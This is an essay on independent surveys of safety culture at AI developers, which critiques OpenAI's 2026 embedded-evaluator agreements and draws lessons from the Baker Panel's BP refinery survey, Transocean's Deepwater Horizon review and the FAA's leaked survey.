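The same clause would ruin a culture survey. Suppose the assessor finds that 63% of the fictional developer's employees think they could delay a launch over a failed test. The only evidence is what employees told the assessor, so nobody can establish the finding independently. If the developer declines to attest to it, the assessor can report only that it asked the question and has an answer it can't publish. Findings about events are a little easier to publish, because a log may confirm that someone cut a test short. The contract for a survey should therefore exempt respondents' answers from attestation and leave the developer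 free to publish a reply.

UA.News reports that Apollo can suggest names but can speak only to authorised employees selected by OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone outside that group approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer with a worry would presumably have to accept that OpenAI will learn that she approached them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October after a dispute over contacts with outsiders, so few of their former colleagues are likely to volunteer. A survey under these terms would be as biased as one that let managers nominate the respondents.

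### Redaction, time to respond and cooling-off periods

The new agreements handle redaction better than an earlier one did. Under the earlier one, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test its system for monitoring agents. CNA reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Under the new agreements, Apollo and Transluce can at least tell readers when redactions have weakened their evidence.

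OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is one of the seven principles for outside assessors that it set out in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay protects everyone when the problem is a security hole that attackers could exploit. But a finding that engineers are afraid of their managers is of no use to attackers, and the developer can't fix the problem in 90 days. For a survey, two weeks should be enough for the developer to correct factual errors and write a reply.

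OpenAI lists conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. A cooling-off period, during which someone may not move from one job to another, can protect a developer's secrets by keeping an assessor's staff from joining a rival. It can also protect the assessment by keeping them from joining the developer they have just assessed, since an assessor who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient. The second restriction matters far more for a culture assessment, because the assessor sees few technical secrets but a lot that could embarrass the developer.

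### The critics, OpenAI's reply and Anthropic's terms

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". thezvi raises an even more relevant objection, that none of the four projects covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but its agreement covers only misbehaviour in one large training run, and a further assessment of monitoring is still under negotiation.

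The three dismissed researchers argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week at the company, he saw outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these conversations were happening at all, given Altman's public promise.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor and makes the final decision on much of what they examine. It also points out that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

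These critics aren't neutral. OpenAI dismissed three of them, and the parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the magazine discloses. But Transluce itself confirms the main fact, writing that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. It also has a process for assessors to get statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

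A cautious pilot is a reasonable way to start, and nobody forced OpenAI to choose four credible organisations, as thezvi acknowledges. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised two months earlier. The follow-up with Transluce, planned for early 2027, should show which reading is right. OpenAI says it will include broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions, which would come closer to assessing safety culture than anything in the current pilots.

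Anthropic's arrangement has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its embedded evaluators, from Accenture, will see more than Transluce does, with employee-like access, according to NPR. But Transluce takes no fee, while Accenture has a sales partnership with Anthropic. Neither Anthropic's nor Accenture's press release addressed the conflict of interest this creates.

Accenture's sales partnership would be a bigger problem for a survey than for testing models. If a model misbehaves in a test, others can re-examine the transcripts. But if survey respondents suspect that Accenture is reading their answers, some will answer more cautiously, and nobody can recover what they would otherwise have said.

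*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) supports including culture in this kind of work because, for many risks, a company's rules and habits matter as much as the model it is handling. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluators may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A survey can help with both points by asking engineers whether anyone changed a plan because of what an outside evaluator found.

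### Standards for evaluators and auditors

METR and Transluce avoid taking fees from the developers they assess but accept free computing power, which is hard to do without when the work consists of running expensive models. A survey of 4,000 people needs hardly any computing power, so a culture assessor doesn't have the same reason to accept anything from the developer.

Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard. An evaluator that uses AEF-1 answers a list of questions about the conditions of its evaluation and its conflicts of interest. Readers can then see, for instance, how little time SecureBio had to test Astra. The disclosure didn't get SecureBio more time, but it does make a rushed evaluation harder to present as a thorough one. A culture assessor could answer most of the same questions, giving the number of approved contacts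 instead of the number of days.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes more demanding audits that cover companies' safety and security practices as well as their models. The institute is a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. It sets out four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. To protect auditors' independence, the institute recommends disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement, cooling-off periods and a search for other ways to pay auditors.

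Standard terms may be the most valuable of these. When four organisations negotiate separately with OpenAI, it can tell each one that the others accepted less. If all four had the same published contract, a developer that wanted a weaker one would have to ask for it in public. The levels of assurance apply less well to surveys, because an assessor can't verify an opinion however much access it has, and a developer that wants to deceive can influence its staff instead of the auditor.

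### Ties beyond money

Some of the strongest ties between assessors and AI companies don't appear in any contract. METR disclosed in a report cited by NPR that it works in Constellation, a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some of the people involved in one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with company staff. It has since adopted a policy of weighing "required skills and potential bias" when deciding who works on what.

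Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. This seems unavoidable in model testing but is much easier to avoid in a culture survey, because plenty of people in hospitals, aviation and nuclear power have the required skills in questionnaire design, interviewing and statistics. They may not understand how a model is trained, so the team also needs one or two AI specialists to help with wording and explain what the answers refer to. The specialists don't need to see individual answers or write the conclusions.

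Former employees of the developer know which questions managers would rather avoid, but they may also have friends, enemies or shares there. The assessor could interview them while preparing the questionnaire and keep them off the team that scores the answers. Anyone who holds shares in the developer or a rival should also stay off that team.

Job prospects can influence assessors who have never met anyone at the developer. A researcher at a nonprofit evaluator knows she could earn several times as much at the company she is assessing. An assessor whose owners have discussed a sale with the company under assessment also has a conflict of interest, even if the talks fail, because they could start again. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire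 values its independence. Goodfire also has a financial tie to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025.

A nonprofit assessor's donors may also have a stake in a developer. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, is also a major donor to AI safety organisations. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), invested in the same round. A nonprofit with such a donor could take no money from any developer and still depend on someone who gains if Anthropic does well. The donor may never mention the investment, and the nonprofit's staff may overcompensate by being especially hard on Anthropic. Readers can't judge either possibility unless they know about the investment.

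The assessor should publish its donors' names, the share of its income that each provides, and any stakes they are known to hold in AI developers. For each team member, it should list past jobs at AI developers, shares in them, partners or close relatives who work for them, and any applications to work for them in the past year. Senior members should agree not to work for the developer they assess for two years after the report. This will put off some good candidates. They may reasonably ask for higher pay in return, so whoever funds the survey should budget for it.

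## Checking the answers and publishing the result

An independent assessor can still get a misleading result, because respondents may be afraid, badly informed or too generous to their employer. The assessor can detect some of these problems by comparing the answers with records kept for other purposes and by interviewing people about what the scores mean. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) recommends combining several methods in this way.

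### Comparing the survey with other evidence

Suppose most respondents say that they could raise a concern and that someone would act on it. The table lists five ways to check that result.

| Other evidence | What would support the good score | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | People give examples of concerns that changed a decision | People describe fear, so respondents may have hidden their views, or the interviewees may be unusual |
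| Log of concerns | Many reports with prompt replies | Few reports, which could mean few dangers, few people noticing them, or silence |
| Log of incidents | Staff report minor problems before they become serious | Serious incidents with no earlier warnings in the log |
| Release records | Launches moved after failed tests | Launches went ahead on schedule despite failed tests |
| Departures | Safety staff leave at about the same rate as others | Critics leave, and the score rises because they have gone |

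A short log of concerns is especially hard to interpret. Suppose the fictional developer's log has 15 safety concerns from the past six months. The assessor can use the survey to ask people whether they raised a concern and whether they held one back. If 90 respondents raised one and 60 others held one back, 150 people had concerns and 40% of them kept quiet, so a lack of concerns doesn't explain the short log. The assessor would also have to explain why 90 people say they reported something when the log has only 15 entries. Several may have reported the same problem, or told a manager who never wrote it down.

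Assessors can use release records to check whether staff are right about their own influence. They should count failed tests before delays, since a developer whose tests all pass has no reason to delay a launch. If five launches went ahead on schedule after a failed test, the 63% of employees who think they could delay a launch may well be wrong. If launches were delayed but most engineers say they couldn't delay one, executives may be making good decisions without telling anyone why. A company can also say it delayed a launch for safety when it actually lacked computing power, so minutes written at the time are better evidence than the announcement.

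Departures from small teams are weak evidence. If a tenth of a company's staff leave each year, a 12-person red team would lose three or more people by chance alone about one year in nine. The assessor should look at several years together.

When survey results are poor but the records look fine, the assessor should usually give the survey more weight, because the developer decides what goes into its records. But a recent dismissal or pay dispute can temporarily lower scores, and interviews should reveal this.

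DNV had an unusually direct way to check its staff cybersecurity survey, because it regularly sends staff fake phishing emails to see who falls for them. Bach and colleagues surveyed staff in one country where they had generally done well in these tests and another where they had done badly. The two countries' overall survey profiles were similar, although only about 34 people responded in the country with the worse test results. An AI developer could arrange a comparable check by letting the assessor, with the board's permission, send a realistic test report through the concern channel and time the response.

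Before seeing the survey results, the assessor should decide which records it will examine and what would count against the survey, and deposit that plan with the questionnaire. An assessor that has already seen the results can explain away nearly any disagreement between the answers and the records.

### The Baker Panel's review of BP

On 23 March 2005 an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. That August the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2005), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent panel on safety management and culture at its five U.S. refineries. BP announced the panel in October, chaired by former Secretary of State James A. Baker III. The other ten members included a union official who monitored refinery safety, a retired admiral from the nuclear navy and a professor of system safety.

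BP formed and funded the panel, which could have made it gentler on the company. *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* still described the panel's work as independent and credible. The Board's own investigation of BP helped, because a soft report from the panel would have looked foolish within months. BP could comment on factual accuracy, but the panel had the final say over the text.

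The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found no suitable questionnaire and wrote its own. The questionnaire's 65 statements covered process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions rather than slips and falls. In May 2006 a research firm visited each refinery, explained how the survey protected anonymity, and showed a video in which Baker, Merritt and the union's president encouraged people to take part. Of 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 (72%) answered, most of them on paper.

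The table's third column gives the share of employees in jobs close to the process who agreed that their refinery's culture encouraged people to raise process safety concerns. The last three columns give the share in each group who said they could not challenge refinery management on process safety without fear of negative consequences.

| Refinery | Response rate | Culture encourages concerns | Operators who could not challenge | Operations managers who could not | Contractors who could not |
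|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 74% | 95% | 14% | 10% | 45% |
| Whiting | 65% | 87% | 16% | 5% | 46% |
| Carson | 67% | 86% | 21% | 8% | 35% |
| Texas City | 76% | 72% | 43% | 22% | 32% |
| Toledo | 71% | 67% | 52% | 24% | 49% |

A single company-wide score would have hidden the 28-point difference between Cherry Point and Toledo. Operators were more likely than operations managers to be afraid at every site, and about twice as likely at the two worst sites. Contractors at Cherry Point were about as likely to be afraid as those at Whiting and Toledo, even though Cherry Point's own employees gave the best answers of all.

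The contractors' answers also depended heavily on the question. At Toledo, only 8% disagreed that the culture encouraged people to raise concerns, but 49% said they couldn't safely challenge refinery management. They may have felt free to report a leak but not to question a manager's decision. An assessor who asked only the general question would have concluded that few of Toledo's contractors were afraid to speak up.

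The panel thought that negative answers approaching 20% deserved more attention from BP's managers, and those above 25% particular attention. It argued that a 60% favourable score, which might be fine in a survey on job satisfaction, isn't good enough where the danger is an explosion. The fictional developer's 63% would be a poor result by this standard if most of the other 37% think they could not delay a launch.

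### What the Baker Panel would have missed

The panel and its staff also interviewed more than 700 people and examined over 340,000 pages of documents, while technical consultants reviewed equipment and records. Operators can feel free to report dangers and still not recognise one that they record themselves. At Whiting, 84% of operators agreed that the culture encouraged people to raise concerns. But the consultants found that pressure had built up behind several rupture disks, thin plates that burst to relieve a vessel when the pressure gets too high. Trapped pressure can stop a disk from bursting when it should. Operators had recorded the problem at seven of eight disks in their quarterly logs for two years. The consultants treated it as an imminent hazard and told managers at once, and BP quickly corrected it.

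A short log of hotline reports can be misleading. BP's confidential hotline received two process safety concerns in 2005 from all five of its US refineries combined. Most of the hourly workers interviewed had never heard of the hotline, and others didn't believe it was anonymous.

Documents helped explain why some staff kept quiet about injuries. Bonuses at the refineries depended partly on injury rates, which gave staff a financial reason not to report injuries. Before 2006, the bonus schemes also did not meaningfully reward process safety. Few employees would think to mention the design of their bonus scheme in a culture survey.

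Cherry Point had excellent scores, but interviews also showed that staff there were so sure of their own judgement that they sometimes resisted safety programmes from head office. The panel worried that this confidence made them less alert to danger. A survey would probably record the same confidence as a strength.

The Baker Panel's other evidence also had weaknesses. BP's lawyers sat in on interviews with senior managers, but not with hourly workers. Only 36 of the interviewees were contractors. BP withheld material including legally privileged documents, personnel evaluations and some emails. At Texas City, the panel's staff interviewed hourly workers before BP began its careful restart of the refinery and interviewed managers months later. This difference in timing may partly explain why the workers were gloomy and the managers optimistic.

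Even with this much evidence, the panel and the Board didn't fully agree. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reports that the panel found no evidence that BP had deliberately skimped on safety to save money, while the Board blamed "drastic cost-cutting". The panel itself wrote, more cautiously, that it did not have enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources. Readers could check the news account against the panel's wording only because they had the whole report.

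BP's own studies had already warned it about Texas City. A 2003 audit criticised the refinery's culture of blame, and consultants delivered another report on its culture in January 2005, two months before the explosion. The refinery's business plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months". Managers had responded with plans that the panel thought had largely failed. After the panel's report, BP agreed to adopt all ten recommendations, including an independent monitor for five years, according to The Independent.

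### Transocean's survey before Deepwater Horizon

In March 2010 the risk consultancy Lloyd's Register examined safety culture at Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Transocean commissioned the review, which covered four rigs and the Houston office, because of accidents and near misses elsewhere in the company, according to Energy Voice. Two inspectors visited the Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March and held focus groups and interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman's summary of New York Times reporting. On 20 April an explosion killed 11 people on the rig.

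The Bulletin's *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010) reports that many of the workers feared reprisals if they reported mistakes or other problems, and said they often saw unsafe behaviour. Across the four rigs, nearly 40% of those interviewed said company officials investigated past problems only to assign blame. But almost everyone felt able to raise concerns and expected action if the matter was "within the immediate control of the rig" (quoted in Government Executive's *Fear Kills*, 2010).

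These findings are compatible. A worker may point out a broken handrail but be afraid to admit his own mistake, or see no point in objecting to a schedule set onshore. Similarly, an AI developer's test engineers may discuss faults in their tests openly but have no influence over the launch date. The assessor should therefore ask separately about problems a team can fix itself and problems that need a decision from management.

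Some workers also said equipment was unreliable because drilling took priority over maintenance, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety*. A separate equipment assessment supported them. The Bulletin reports that key components, including parts of the blowout preventer, which is meant to seal a well in an emergency, had not been fully inspected since 2000, although guidelines required a full inspection every three to five years. Inspection dates don't depend on workers' morale, so they are strong evidence that the complaint was justified.

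The rig's injury record looked better. A Transocean spokesperson, quoted in Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety*, pointed to seven consecutive years without a lost-time incident. But an injury record shows little about whether a blowout preventer works, and this one may be incomplete if workers were afraid to report injuries.

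None of this proves that the survey predicted the explosion. The 40% figure covers four rigs, and only one of them exploded. The survey also focused on Transocean's own crew, who made up 79 of the 126 people on board that day. BP was leasing the rig, so people outside Transocean could influence decisions about the well without their views appearing in the results.

Transocean kept the report confidential, and the public didn't learn of it until the New York Times obtained a copy in July. Transocean's summary described safety management on the rig as "relatively strong", and a spokesman complained that the newspaper had taken the criticisms out of context, according to Reuters' *Gulf rig worker survey showed safety concerns*. The company's and the newspaper's accounts could both be accurate, since the report evidently contained praise as well as accounts of fear, but readers couldn't judge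 the balance without the full text. The press accounts don't suggest that the findings changed anything on the rig before the explosion, though even a willing company would have had little time to act in five weeks.

### The FAA's unpublished survey

In late 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, the FAA surveyed the roughly 7,000 staff of its aviation safety office. About a quarter answered. Nearly half of the respondents disagreed that the FAA makes data-driven safety decisions regardless of external pressure, and one employee compared meetings with industry to bringing "Nerf weapons" to a knife fight. The agency didn't publish the report, but excerpts leaked to the press in 2020.

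The excerpts sound alarming, but outsiders can't judge how widespread the problem was. Nearly half of the quarter of staff who answered disagreed, so the share of all staff who disagreed could be anywhere from about 12% to about 87%, depending on the views of those who didn't answer. Response rates by unit could have shown whether the critics were mostly engineers who deal with Boeing, whose views would matter most here, or people in offices with little involvement in decisions about Boeing. The leaker may also have picked the worst passages.

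Congress responded with the 2020 law requiring yearly assessments, but the public does not have the full 2019 results to compare them with. Even the National Academies committee, whose task included drawing on the FAA's internal safety culture assessments, had not seen the 2019 survey and had to rely on press reports.

After the leak, the FAA also set up a confidential reporting system for these staff, who had filed about 400 reports by January 2022. The committee calculated that about 6% of the workforce would have filed one if each report came from a different person. Without the survey, it is hard to tell whether that is a healthy rate of reporting or a small fraction of what staff had seen.

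### What the assessor should publish

A reader who wasn't involved should be able to work out how far to trust the result. The report therefore needs:

- the exact wording of every question and the share of people who chose each answer
- the number of people invited and the number who answered, by group where this is safe
- who paid, how much, and what other ties the assessor has to the developer
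- the people, records and systems to which the developer refused access
- the place of each redaction and, where possible, the reason for it
- the developer's comments, kept separate from the findings
- the date of the next survey and who will run it

The Baker Panel pointed out that if a report gives only the favourable share, a reader who sees 75% can't tell whether the other 25% disagreed or didn't know. Publishing the number of respondents in each group lets readers check the totals. The panel's counts for the five refineries add up to 7,399, which is 52 fewer than its total, presumably because some people didn't say where they worked. That gap is harmless, but the same check could reveal that an assessor had left out a whole department.

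Publication should never depend on the developer's comments. At OpenAI, by contrast, publishing findings from its staff can depend on the company's attestation. A developer that thinks a question was misleading should say so beside the result, so readers can judge the objection themselves.

Publishing the questionnaire also lets other companies use it, though they may not. *The impact of the BP baker report* surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list two years after the Baker Panel reported. Respondents knew the report and thought its findings applied beyond Texas City, but indicated that few organisations had used its questionnaire.

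The National Academies committee also cites an argument for leaving the organisation in charge of its own assessment. If managers hand the work to outsiders, staff may conclude that the managers don't really care, and the managers may feel less committed to acting on the findings. This is a good reason to make the developer responsible for responding to the findings, but it doesn't justify letting the developer control them, because managers can commit to fixing a problem that someone else reported.

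### Does publication change the answers?

Publishing a score gives staff a reason to raise it by answering more favourably. An engineer who owns shares may do so to protect the company, especially if she thinks a rival's staff will do the same. Suppose 59% of the fictional developer's employees truly hold a favourable view and 10% of the rest answer favourably anyway. The survey result is then 63%. If publication raises that 10% to 25%, the result is 69%, and the developer can announce a six-point improvement even though employees' views haven't changed.

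Managers may also start working on the score instead of the problems behind it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. For example, BP's own investigators found no direct evidence that staff at Texas City deliberately hid incidents, but they warned that bonuses tied to injury rates could discourage reporting. A developer that tied managers' pay to survey scores would create the same problem, and managers could improve their scores by asking staff to be "constructive". The contract should rule that out.

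There is little sign that publicity distorted the answers to the Baker Panel's survey. BP's workers knew that a prominent panel was conducting it, and the panel held public meetings near their refineries, but half of Toledo's operators still said they feared challenging management. However, the Texas City explosion was recent, and the workers' union supported the survey. Staff at a successful AI developer that is about to sell shares may be more protective of their company.

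An assessor can reduce the pressure by combining several developers' results, as Britain's bank-funded survey did, so that no respondent can damage her own company. But combined results can conceal a badly run company, so delaying publication seems better. If the assessor publishes each developer's results under its name six months later, an answer given in March can't spoil a share sale in April, and the developer has time to start fixing problems. The delay has to be the same whatever the results show, or the developer will want more time whenever the results are bad.

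The board and any responsible regulator should receive the findings immediately. If the assessor learns of an urgent danger, it should tell the developer the same day, as the Baker Panel's consultants did at Whiting, while taking care not to identify whoever mentioned it.

Keeping the report secret may not protect the company. The FAA and Transocean surveys both leaked, and the public saw the most damaging passages first. A company that expects a leak has some reason to publish the full report on a planned date instead.

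### Warning signs in a finished report

| Warning sign | Possible innocent reason | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises while the response rate falls | Staff are tired of surveys | Numbers of favourable and unfavourable answers in both years |
| The report gives percentages but no counts | The assessor is protecting small groups | Numbers invited and responding for the whole company |
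| A question from last year is missing | The work has changed | The old wording and the reason for dropping it |
| Contractors received invitations but have no separate results | Too few answered | The number who answered |
| Every department has nearly the same score | Conditions really are similar | Proof that the assessor chose the groups before seeing the answers |
| The developer refused nothing | It cooperated fully | A list of everything the assessor requested |

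A rising score with a falling response rate deserves the most suspicion. Last year 1,320 of the fictional developer's employees answered the question about delaying a launch, and 864 of them, or 65.5%, were favourable. Suppose this year 960 answer and 720 are favourable. The score has risen to 75%, although favourable answers have fallen by 144. Unfavourable answers have fallen from 456 to 240. Perhaps many critics changed their minds, but the same figures would appear if nobody did and 216 critics stopped answering. Following up a random sample of the people who didn't reply would help show which happened.

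A low response rate can have causes other than fear. The response rate to the cybersecurity survey was 30% in one of DNV's two countries and 67% in the other. Bach and colleagues think the lower rate was partly because staff had learned not to trust links in emails, and some took the invitation for phishing. Employees of an AI developer may be just as wary, so the assessor should announce the survey through a channel they already trust.

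If the same problem appears in one report after another, the survey may be working well while the company ignores its findings. Each assessment report should list the previous year's main findings, what the developer promised to do about them and what it has done. If engineers say for a second year that nobody answers their safety reports, the assessor should ask to see the unanswered reports rather than settle for another promise to listen.
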